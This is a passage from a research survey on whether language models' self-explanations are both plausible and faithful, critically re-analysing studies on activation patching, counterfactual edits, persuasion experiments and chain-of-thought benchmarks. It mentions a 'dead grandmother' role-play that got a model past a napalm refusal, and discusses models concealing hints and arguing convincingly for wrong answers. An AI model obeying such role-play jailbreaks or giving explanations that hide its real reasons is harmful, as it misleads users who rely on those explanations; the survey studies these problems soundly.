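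Like Jacovi and Goldberg, who use the example of a judge, they worry about high-stakes decisions. In their example, a doctor accepts a model's prediction of epilepsy because the model cites blood counts and serotonin levels, when it really used the weekday of the appointment. They think a plausible explanation is better for a student who asks for the value of 5!, because the student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even though the model may have memorised the answer.

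In another example, GPT-3.5 refused to give instructions for making napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. It complied when the user asked it to play a dead grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the first explanation was unfaithful, since "napalm" appears in both requests. But "napalm" could have caused the refusal, and the story could have outweighed it the second time.

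Their claim is about the levels of plausibility and faithfulness, and it does not imply anything about the correlation between them. Suppose three explanations score 90, 92 and 94 for plausibility and 20, 30 and 40 for faithfulness. All three are much more plausible than faithful, yet the two scores are perfectly correlated. Even comparing levels requires a common scale, and there is no obvious way to convert between readers' average rating and the share of edits that an explanation mentions. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure a correlation and instead argue from examples and other people's results.

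### Three ways to score plausibility

The most direct method is to ask people. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated 80 explanations from two Llama models. The average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 after training meant to make their explanations consistent with their decisions. Nearly every explanation got full marks, so the ratings varied too little to show a correlation with anything else. The researchers did not ask the students to compare explanations or judge faithfulness.

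Many studies instead measure overlap with words that human annotators marked as evidence. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a passage listing the towns and dates of the Lincoln–Douglas debates is the evidence for the claim that they happened in Alton, Illinois. The annotator marked "Alton", "on", "October" and "15", while Llama 3 8B chose "Alton", "October", "Illinois" and "debates". Two of the four words in each list also appear in the other, so the usual overlap score (F1, the harmonic mean of the share of each list found in the other) is 0.5. But "Illinois" and "debates" are surely better evidence for the claim than "on" and "15".

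*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a question can have several valid explanations, so closeness to one human explanation is too narrow a standard. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds that overlap scores may not suit free-text explanations, which have no marked words to match.

The remaining option is to have another language model rate the explanations. This is quick and works on free text, but the score depends on what the model was told to look for.

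### Models that do well on both

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared a judge's ratings with a measure of faithfulness taken from inside the model. Their technique, activation patching, finds out which parts of a model's internal activity affect its output. In one of their examples, two girls are hanging tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether it follows that the curtains are red. Patching then takes three runs:

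1. The model reads the original text and answers "no". The researchers store its internal state at every token and every layer.
2. The model reads the text with "blue" changed to "red", which makes "no" much less probable.
3. The model reads the changed text again, but the researchers put back one stored state from the first run.

The effect of that state is the probability of "no" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If restoring the state raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the effect is 0.3. Repeating the third run for each token and layer, from the changed word onwards, produces a grid of effects for the answer, *C*ₐ. Yeo and colleagues then make a second grid, *C*ₑ, for the words of the explanation, averaging over those words. The score is

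Causal Faithfulness = 1 − cosine distance(*C*ₑ, *C*ₐ)

The score is 1 if the two grids have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. A high score means that the answer and the explanation depend on the same places in the network. The explanation could still be false, since a model could use the word "blue" and generate an incorrect description of how that word affected the answer.

Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions. To measure plausibility, they had GPT-4o rate explanations from e-SNLI and ComVE on six statements, giving −1, 0 or 1 for each. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated, more strongly on ComVE, and the models trained to follow instructions tended to score high on both. The researchers urge caution because the sample is small. Although they used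 100 questions per task, the correlation compares models, so it has only six data points.

The judge's instructions are a further problem. One of the six statements was "This explanation of how the AI model works is accurate", and GPT-4o was instructed to agree if the explanation reflected the model's decision-making. That could not be determined from its input, which contained only the question, the options, the answer, the explanation and some human-written explanations for reference. A sixth of the plausibility score is therefore a guess about faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg said people should not judge by reading.

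As with marked words, the reference explanations support the correct answer, so wrong answers will probably lower a model's plausibility score. Accuracy and faithfulness are strongly correlated in this study (Pearson correlations of 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on ComVE, calculated from the published scores). The smallest model without instruction training got 52 per cent on ComVE, where guessing would give about 50, and its faithfulness score was −0.06. The link between plausibility and faithfulness may largely reflect the difference between models that can do the task and models that cannot.

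We can infer little from this about single answers, as a question from a third dataset shows. Asked what kind of parents make the happiest child, both 27-billion-parameter models chose "loving couple". The instruction-following model explained that a loving couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, and its explanation scored 0.56. The other model wrote that birth, sex and adoption are related to parents, "but loving couple best describes parents". That explanation scored higher, at 0.70, though hardly anyone would find it more convincing.

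### Medical explanations

*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scored six small models on two sets of medical questions. QPain describes patients who may need pain relief, and PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of research papers.

| Model | QPain, plausibility | QPain, faithfulness | PubMedQA, plausibility | PubMedQA, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
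| Meditron 7B | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Phi 3.5 3.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Plausibility is higher than faithfulness in every row, as Agarwal and colleagues would expect, but the two are positively correlated, at 0.37 on QPain and 0.79 on PubMedQA. Shailya and colleagues do not report these coefficients, which were calculated from their unrounded scores. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which requires about 0.81 with only six models. Gemma's plausibility score is nearly the same on both datasets, but its faithfulness score is almost three times as high on PubMedQA, so the plausibility of its explanations does not indicate which dataset they are more faithful on.

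The scoring explains much of the gap in levels. Half the plausibility score is consistency, defined as 1 minus the variance in how similar repeated explanations are to an expert's. This variance is small because the similarities lie between 0 and 1. Even if a model's explanations swung between similarities of 0.3 and 0.9, its consistency would be about 0.9. All the models scored at least 0.96 for consistency, which adds nearly half a point to every plausibility score. The other half measures similarity to the expert's text, with extra weight on shared medical terms, and no person rated the explanations.

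The faithfulness score is the average of three tests. One checks whether an explanation can answer questions that a larger model wrote about it, which seems closer to coherence than to faithfulness. Another reverses the explanation and checks whether the answer reverses too. The last removes key words from the input and rewards the model for replying "unknown", and Shailya and colleagues note that Meditron gains from this because it tends to say "unknown" anyway. Their published totals also differ from the averages of the published test scores. For Llama 3 on QPain, the total is 0.58 but the three scores average 0.46. Using the averages instead lowers the correlation on QPain from 0.37 to 0.12 and raises the one on PubMedQA to 0.86. I would not rely on either correlation.

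### Models that edit their own input

The clearest model-level evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, in which Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked models to explain their answers by rewriting the input so that the answer would change. For example, a model might classify "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. It must then make the review positive with as few changes as possible, and might call the movie "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The model classifies the new version in a separate request. If the answer changes, the edit counts as faithful because the model correctly identified what would change its answer.

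Kalyvas and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of edits that fell on words annotators had marked as evidence. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how often the edits flipped the answer and 0.78 with the share of edits on marked words. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4 per cent in the smallest Llama to 89 per cent in the largest, and the share of edits on marked words rose from 33 to 50 per cent.

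Both figures are correlations with model size. Kalyvas and colleagues do not correlate how human-like the edits are with how faithful they are, but their tables contain the data needed to do so. With the basic prompt, the rank correlation between the two across the ten models is 0.83 on film reviews and 0.76 on e-SNLI. Holding size constant reduces these to about 0.16 and 0.23, too small to distinguish from chance with ten models. So larger models do better on both, but there is no good evidence that models with more human-like edits are more faithful than others of similar size.

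A model can also pass the test by being good at the task. If it can write a clearly positive review and classify it correctly, its answer will usually change from negative to positive, even if it can't identify why it classified the first version as negative.

### Changing the prompt

Comparing prompts on the same model removes the effect of model size. In a second condition, the model made its edit in the same conversation as its original answer. In a third, it first listed the words that had caused its answer and then could change only those. Kalyvas and colleagues report that listing the words first made the edits more human-like but less faithful, and conclude that this step can make explanations look better without making them more faithful. The averages below come from their tables and cover both tasks and all ten models.

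| Prompt | Edits that flip the answer (%) | Share of edits on marked words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Same conversation | 65.4 | 42.7 |
| List the words first | 62.9 | 46.5 |

The edits clearly became more human-like, but whether they became less faithful depends on the comparison. Listing the words first gave a lower flip rate than editing in the same conversation in 13 of 20 cases, but a higher one than the basic prompt in 11 of 20. The basic prompt is probably the fairer comparison, since it also leaves out the earlier conversation, and the average flip rate barely differed between the two.

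Listing the words first lowered the flip rate more consistently in the larger Qwen models. The rate fell on both tasks for the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions, by up to 11 percentage points. These models already flipped their answers more than 80 per cent of the time, and the restriction may have kept them from making edits they needed. The largest Llama model showed no such drop. Overall, a prompt can make explanations noticeably more human-like while leaving their faithfulness unchanged or slightly lower.

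### More training on the task

Fayyaz and colleagues followed three models through ten rounds of training, which raised their accuracy. The training tasks were e-SNLI, the fact-checking set FEVER, and MedicalBios, where the task is to identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography. At each stage, they asked the model to list the words that justified its answer and compared the list with the words annotators had chosen. To score faithfulness, they masked the listed words and checked whether the answer changed. The table gives Pearson correlations with accuracy over the course of training.

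| Task | Model | Accuracy and overlap with marked words | Accuracy and flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral 7B | −0.35 | 0.68 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 2 7B | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 8B | −0.90 | 0.58 |
| FEVER | Mistral 7B | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| FEVER | Llama 2 7B | −0.36 | 0.55 |
| FEVER | Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| MedicalBios | Mistral 7B | 0.16 | −0.60 |
| MedicalBios | Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | −0.65 |
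| MedicalBios | Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | −0.91 |

I doubt that there is a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, even though the two correlations have opposite signs in eight of the nine rows. Most of the overlap correlations are not statistically significant. The flip-rate correlations also seem to combine the models' own lists with highlights computed from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. And the two scores come from different explanations, because Fayyaz and colleagues asked for explanations of the true answer when measuring overlap and of the model's own answer when measuring faithfulness.

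The flip rates also have a simpler explanation, which is that Mistral began using the text only after training. Before training, it got 31 per cent on e-SNLI, where guessing among the three options would give 33, and masking every word of the text changed none of its answers, so no list of words could have scored well. After training, masking could change its answers, so the flip rate rose with accuracy.

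On MedicalBios, the models started out at 83 to 90 per cent. After further training, Mistral's overlap with the annotators barely changed (from 44 to 45 on a scale of 100), but the flip rate for its own lists fell from 19 to 9 per cent. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to use more clues, so masking a few words left enough others to support the same answer.

Comparing word lists for the same model and task avoids some of these problems. After the models were trained on e-SNLI, masking the words in their own lists changed 16 per cent of answers for Mistral, 33 per cent for Llama 2 and 22 per cent for Llama 3. Masking randomly chosen words changed about 27 per cent for each model, and masking the words that annotators had marked changed 50 or 51 per cent. The models' lists also did worse than the annotators' on the other two tasks.

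Some of the gap arises because models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, so there was less to mask. The rest makes sense given the questions. In one, the text says that five children are playing soccer and the claim is that ten are playing. The annotator marked "five" and "ten", and Llama 3 chose "children" and "playing". Without the numbers there is no contradiction, so a model that can do the task should change its answer when they are masked. Such a model uses the same evidence as people do, so the explanation that people would find more convincing is also the more faithful one by this test. There is no reason to expect this of a model that cannot do the task.

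### From one question to the next

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for a correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across individual questions. They used highlights rather than self-explanations, and computed them from gradients or from attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words.

Their test keeps the highlighted fifth of the words, removes the rest and measures how much support for the original answer remains:

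Retention = (*s*(highlight) − *s*(empty)) / (*s*(full) − *s*(empty))

Here *s* is the model's score for its original answer given the highlighted words, no text or the full text. For the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", suppose the score is 0.78 with the full text, 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeat this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the highlight has higher retention than 46 of them, its win rate is 92 per cent.

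On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared each highlight's win rate with its overlap with the words annotators had marked, for three models and both kinds of highlight. The six correlations lie between −0.018 and 0.033, and none is close to significant. With roughly 400 questions per model, they calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so they could have missed a smaller one. But even a correlation of 0.14 would account for only 2 per cent of the variation, too little to be useful to a reader.

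The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the win rate depends on how the other words are removed. Deleting them leaves "gorgeous seductive", while replacing them with words from other examples gives something like "gorgeous a seductive an". In this example, replacing the words instead of deleting them lowers retention from 0.79 to 0.39 and the win rate from 92 to 68 per cent. For the same set of Llama 3.2 attention highlights on e-SNLI, the average win rate is 86.4 per cent with deletion, well above chance, but 42.6 per cent with replacement, which is worse than random words. For Qwen 2.5, the two methods give win rates within one percentage point of each other.

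Deletion creates strange, shortened text, and filling in can add misleading clues, so neither method is obviously right. If the two methods also disagree about individual questions, at least one of them contains a lot of error, which pulls correlations towards zero. It is unclear from the table of correlations which method was used.

The absence of a correlation may also reflect the choice of models. One of the three was GPT-2, which scored between 31 and 34 per cent on e-SNLI in the same study's tests of different prompts, no better than guessing. Another was Mistral 7B, which also scored no better than guessing before training in experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues, though they may have used a different version and different prompts. If a model is guessing, the evidence that people would use has no special influence on its answers, so an explanation's overlap with that evidence should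 not predict its faithfulness. Repeating the test on models that had learned the task would show whether the absence of a correlation is more general.

### What the studies compared

The results conflict less when sorted by what the researchers compared and what they counted as plausible.

| Study | Compared | Plausibility | Relation to faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | Six models | GPT-4o's ratings | Positive |
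| Shailya and colleagues | Six models | Similarity to an expert's text, and consistency | Positive, not significant |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Ten models | Edits on marked words | Positive, mostly through size |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Three prompts | Edits on marked words | Plausibility up, faithfulness mixed |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Stages of training | Overlap with marked words | Opposite trends in most cases |
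| Basu and Chakraborty | Single questions | Overlap with marked words | None detected |

All the positive results compare models of different ability. A more capable model writes better explanations, makes better edits and uses the evidence that people would use, so it scores higher on both plausibility and faithfulness. Within a single model, or among models of the same size, the relation between the two is weak, mixed or undetectable.

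None of the studies in the table asked people whether an explanation convinced them. The annotators whose words serve as the standard never saw the models' explanations. The three graduate students did rate explanations written by models, but their ratings were not compared with faithfulness. So there is almost no evidence on whether a convincing free-text explanation from a particular model is more likely to be faithful. The evidence on single questions concerns computed highlights. An explanation of a wrong answer can also be persuasive.

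The students' ratings also suggest that such a test would be hard to run on ordinary explanations. If Agarwal and colleagues are right about how convincing explanations generally are, people will find nearly all of a good model's explanations convincing, including the unfaithful ones. Researchers would need finer ratings, or questions on which the same model's explanations vary much more in quality.

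## When an answer is wrong, is its explanation less convincing or less faithful?

A reader with one answer from one model wants to know whether a wrong answer can usually be recognized by its explanation, either because the explanation is unconvincing or because it doesn't match what the model did. A comparison between models doesn't help with that.

The explanation for a wrong answer need not be less convincing or less faithful. Suppose a model divides 60 by 4, gets 16, writes that down and multiplies by $5 to reach $80. The explanation is faithful, and because it shows the mistake, anyone who checks the division can correct the total to $75.

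A right answer can also have an unfaithful explanation. In one example from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered an algebra question with E, which was wrong. When asked again with a hint that the answer was B, the model wrote a derivation of B, the correct answer, without mentioning the hint. A reader checking the derivation line by line would find no errors. The hint may not have caused the correct answer in every case like this, because a fresh attempt without it solved 59 per cent of such problems.

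### Arguing for a wrong answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how far an explanation can change people's opinion of an answer. They took 100 questions from two multiple-choice datasets, Social IQA (about social situations) and CommonsenseQA, and kept the right answer and one random wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. For example, one question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many households share bedrooms.

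People recruited online rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each combination, which gave 3,000 ratings. The table shows how the average rating differed from ratings other people gave without reading any argument.

| Dataset | Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
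|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | Right | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social IQA | Wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| CommonsenseQA | Right | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA | Wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

A supporting argument made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less so. Palta and colleagues suggest this is because people expect others to say no more than they need to. If someone argues at length that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners may infer that it is merely plausible. Alternatively, the new raters may have been stricter than those in the earlier study, in which case the argument reduced the plausibility of right answers by less than the table shows and increased that of wrong answers by more.

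But stricter raters would not explain why the scores for right and wrong answers moved closer together. Without arguments, right answers scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones on Social IQA and 1.94 points higher on CommonsenseQA. With supporting arguments, the gaps were 1.03 and 1.05. People still found the right answers more convincing, but the arguments had reduced the difference by over 40 per cent.

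Palta and colleagues also had 17 language models rate the same answers. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. They also raised the models' ratings of right answers. A study that uses a model to judge plausibility may therefore overestimate how much arguments for wrong answers persuade people.

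Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, picked a "second-best" answer to each of 500 commonsense questions, which they considered only slightly worse than the right one. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, they picked "trouble". They told three models to convince an audience that the second-best answer was definitely correct. Online workers rated how convincing that answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

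| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but the "before" scores differ by up to 0.78, more than the largest increase. They should be nearly equal, because at that point the workers had seen only the question and the option, which seem to have been the same for all three models. GPT-4's explanations produced the largest increase but also the lowest final score. The experiment suggests that explanations make wrong answers somewhat more convincing, but its estimates of how much are not very reliable. It also included no right answers for comparison.

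### What people said they relied on

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) compared right and wrong answers. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 MMLU questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations for answers the researchers had supplied, in assigned styles that ranged from citing statistics to flattering the reader. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

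| Basis for the rating | Trust, wrong answer | Trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People based about 65 per cent of their ratings on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Among these ratings, the difference in trust between right and wrong answers was tiny and not significant (*p* = 0.253). Fan and colleagues conclude that people can't detect a wrong answer when its explanation is persuasive.

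But this comparison leaves out many of the people who could detect it. A participant who knew that an answer was wrong would probably say so, and the rating would then count as based on knowledge. Most of the people left in the first row had nothing better than the explanation to judge by. Combining the two rows covers 85 per cent of the ratings for wrong answers and 89 per cent for right ones, and raises the difference in trust from 0.06 points to about 0.4.

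Fan and colleagues also used language models and manual review to filter out the explanations that looked least trustworthy before showing the rest to participants. That makes sense for a study of deliberate deception, but it removes clumsy explanations that might have revealed that an answer was wrong. Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone were the most effective at gaining trust. Trust in wrong answers was about one point lower on easy questions than on hard ones, presumably because more participants knew the answers to the easy ones.

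*From Plausible to Actionable* cites all three experiments as evidence that people often find self-explanations persuasive when the model is wrong. However, none of them tested self-explanations in the sense used here, because researchers chose the answers and told a model to defend them. The experiments show how convincing the case for a wrong answer can be, but not how convincing a model's explanation usually is when the mistake is its own. Such an explanation might contain an obvious arithmetic slip or rest on a misconception that the reader shares. The experiments also have no bearing on faithfulness, because the real reason for each answer was the researchers' instruction.

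### Reliance that the text does not justify

To compare the faithfulness of right and wrong answers, researchers need a score for each answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, developed one based on which earlier steps a model uses. Suppose the question is how many items there are in three boxes of 4 pens and two boxes of 5 pencils, and the model writes:

1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pens.
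2. There are 2 × 5 = 10 pencils.
3. Altogether there are 12 + 10 = 22 items.

It then answers 22. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and the answer follows from step 3 alone. Liu and colleagues used a strong language model to identify these links. For each step and for the answer, they then compared the tested model's predictions when it was given the question alone, the question with the supporting steps, or the question with all the earlier steps.

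The change in the predictions between the first two situations is the reliance that the text justifies, *D*₂. The further change when the model also has the other steps is the reliance that it does not justify, *D*₁. Adding these up over the whole chain gives

Unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

If *D*₁ is 2 and *D*₂ is 8, the score is 0.2, so a fifth of the model's reliance on earlier text is on steps that do not support what it wrote next. The same formula works for the answer alone. The score overlaps with both dependence and disclosure, because it measures whether the steps the model relies on are the ones it presents as its grounds.

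As a check, Liu and colleagues privately told a model that an expert agreed with its original answer, and instructed it not to mention this. The answer's score rose on all three datasets, for example from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent on the mathematics set MATH. The formula counts only reliance on earlier steps, so the message must have affected the score indirectly, perhaps because the supporting steps had less to contribute.

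They tested five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on MATH, on a harder mathematics set, and on questions that require combining several facts. They compared wrong answers with right ones using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, minus the chance that it scores lower. The results for the largest model, Qwen3 30B, are below. A positive number means that wrong answers were less faithful.

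| Dataset | Score for the answer | Score for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.25 | −0.18 |

These differences are small. A delta of 0.19 means the wrong answer has the higher score in about 59 per cent of pairs, ignoring ties. The sign also depends on the dataset and the choice of score, and the other models showed no consistent pattern either.

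The difference in *D*₂ for the answer was clearer. Qwen3 30B's wrong answers depended more on the supporting steps than its correct ones did, with deltas of 0.53, 0.25 and 0.42. The effect was weaker in the other models. This pattern fits the earlier finding that answers depend more on the steps when a question is hard.

Uncertainty predicted unfaithfulness better than correctness did. Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens while writing the answer. In every model and dataset, more uncertain answers had higher unfaithfulness scores, with Spearman correlations from 0.330 to 0.796. This holds only for the answer's own score, since Qwen3 30B's correlations for the whole chain were between 0.04 and 0.15.

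The measure itself may produce part of the relation. If the supporting steps already make the model almost certain, the remaining steps can hardly change its prediction, so *D*₁ will be small.

Unfaithfulness is correlated with uncertainty but not with being wrong, even though models are usually less certain when they are wrong. This is possible because two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. For example, if unfaithfulness has a correlation of 0.6 with uncertainty, and uncertainty has a correlation of 0.4 with being wrong, the correlation between unfaithfulness and being wrong can be anywhere from −0.49 to 0.97. A model can also be sure of a wrong answer, which would weaken this link.

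### Chains labelled by people

Angdembay and colleagues found a much stronger relation in FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that human annotators labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The chains come from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the questions cover logic, algebra, biology and popular misconceptions. The table divides 1,303 of the chains by whether the answer was right. The last column gives the average score on an automatic test that removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Those scores exist only for Llama and Qwen.

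| Answer | Human label | Chains | Step-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | 682 | 0.230 |
| Right | Unfaithful | 107 | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 281 | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 233 | 0.397 |

The annotators called 45 per cent of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14 per cent of those with right answers. Across individual chains, the correlation between being right and being faithful is about 0.35. Of the unfaithful chains, 69 per cent led to wrong answers.

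The labels may exaggerate this. Angdembay and colleagues concede that the annotators plausibly knew which answers were right, which may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning behind wrong answers. The annotators also had to judge faithfulness largely by reading, which Jacovi and Goldberg advised against. Even so, the annotators accepted the chains for more than half of the wrong answers as faithful, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model misdescribed its reasoning.

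On the step-removal test, however, wrong answers depended more on their steps than right ones did, with average scores of about 0.38 and 0.27. If dependence is the standard, the wrong answers in this collection have the more faithful explanations. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can solve a problem can also recover the answer when one step is missing. A model that has constructed steps to fit a particular answer may need all of them.

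They then tested how well automatic measures could identify the chains that people had called unfaithful, scoring each measure from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Calling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful scores 0.696, and no automatic measure did better. The best of them, step removal, reached 0.651, and only when its scores were reversed so that high dependence counted as a sign of unfaithfulness. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge without the answer key, scored 0.782.

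On chains that led to right answers, three of the measures scored between 0.63 and 0.67, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.830. On chains that led to wrong answers, GPT-4o mini fell to 0.679, and none of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance, though a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. A measure can therefore look useful on a mixed set of answers mainly because it helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. It may not help someone who already knows that a model made a mistake and wants to know whether the chain faithfully shows how it happened.

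Defending an answer on request, as models do in the persuasion studies, may be a poor stand-in for what happens when a model misdescribes its reasoning unprompted. Angdembay and colleagues had seven open models either solve maths problems or justify correct answers they had been given. Probes like those in Ye and colleagues' study could tell the two kinds of text apart in all seven models, but such probes did not detect unfaithfulness in the human-labelled chains from Llama and Qwen. Probes trained on answers that had changed after an unmentioned hint did somewhat better, at least for Llama on wrong answers (0.616 on average).

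### Right answers after a mistake in the text

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied cases where older models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B) reached right answers despite a mistake in their steps. They collected maths word problems that each model had solved correctly, changed a number in the solution and let the model continue from there.

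In one problem, Josie has a 10-acre farm, each acre produces 5 tons of grapes, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. Yee and colleagues changed the tons per acre in the model's solution to 7. The model then wrote "10 acres * 5 tons/acre" and reached the correct total of 100 barrels without mentioning the 7. They call this an unfaithful recovery. In a faithful recovery, the model points out the mistake before correcting it.

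The researchers read and labelled the responses by hand. All three models recovered more often when the mistake was large (101 too high) than when it was small (1 too high). Large mistakes led GPT-4 to make more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while Claude and Llama mainly made more silent ones. GPT-4 was most likely to correct a number openly if the right figure appeared earlier in the text, and least likely if the researchers had changed the number in two places. These differences had less effect on its silent corrections.

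Yee and colleagues take these differences as evidence that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. The evidence that the two kinds differ is stronger than the evidence about what happens inside the model during a silent recovery. In Josie's case, the model probably reread the 5 in the question, and the multiplication it wrote down may be exactly what it did. The text is inconsistent, but the only wrong number in it is the one the researchers inserted.

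They count reasoning as faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which ties faithfulness to accuracy in the same way as Barez and colleagues' soundness requirement. A model that openly carried the 7 through and answered 140 barrels would probably fail that standard.

### Studies that leave out wrong answers

Yee and colleagues started only with problems that the models had solved, as did Jia and Mu in their experiment with corrupted steps. Other researchers discard wrong answers before scoring explanations. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) did this in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, which tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. In one test, similar to Kalyvas and colleagues', the model edits a film review to reverse its sentiment. The edit passes if the model then gives the edited review the requested label.

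A wrong answer can let a model pass this test without editing anything. Suppose a review is positive but the model calls it negative. The researchers go by the true label, so they ask the model to edit the review to make it negative. The model can return the review unchanged, call it negative again and pass. Madsen and colleagues therefore scored only the correctly classified items. Another solution would be to ask for the opposite of the model's answer, which would keep the wrong answers in the test. Fayyaz and colleagues kept misclassified items in their study.

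Leaving out wrong answers makes it impossible to compare them with right ones and can also distort comparisons between models. The table shows two invented cases, each with three models that answer the same 100 questions.

| Case | Model | Right answers | Faithful, all answers (%) | Faithful, right answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation hidden | Weak | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Relation hidden | Middling | 75 | 65 | 80 |
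| Relation hidden | Strong | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Relation created | Weak | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Relation created | Middling | 75 | 60 | 53 |
| Relation created | Strong | 100 | 60 | 60 |

In the upper half, every model explains 80 per cent of its right answers faithfully and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. More accurate models therefore give more faithful explanations overall, but a researcher who looks only at right answers finds 80 per cent for all three models and sees no relation between accuracy and faithfulness.

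In the lower half, faithfulness depends only on the question, not on the model or whether its answer is right. Explanations are faithful for 40 per cent of the 50 easy questions and 80 per cent of the 50 hard ones. A test of dependence could produce this pattern, since answers to hard questions tend to depend more on the steps. The weak model gets only the easy questions right, the middling one also gets half of the hard ones, and the strong one gets everything right. Among right answers, the stronger models seem more faithful only because a larger share of their right answers are to hard questions.

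Comparing the models only on questions that all of them got right would remove the false relation in the lower half, because each would score 40 per cent on the easy questions. To reveal the real relation in the upper half, researchers have to score the wrong answers as well and report them separately. Madsen and colleagues' models differed considerably in accuracy, so each was scored on a different selection of questions. Their main conclusion, that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, therefore applies to questions the models could answer correctly.

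## How far do measurement choices decide the correlation?

The choice of test can create or hide a correlation, as can the choice of which answers to score. For ordinary questions, nobody knows a model's real reasons for its answers, so researchers can't check their tests against them, and every faithfulness score is a proxy. Some proxies have faults that affect correlations directly. The same-answer rate rises with accuracy as a matter of arithmetic, the phi-CCT depends on how many edits change the answer, and Basu and Chakraborty's win rates depend on how they removed the other words.

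### Eleven models under several tests

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran a range of published tests on the same models and questions. They tested base and chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, plus the much older GPT-2, on 100 questions per task.

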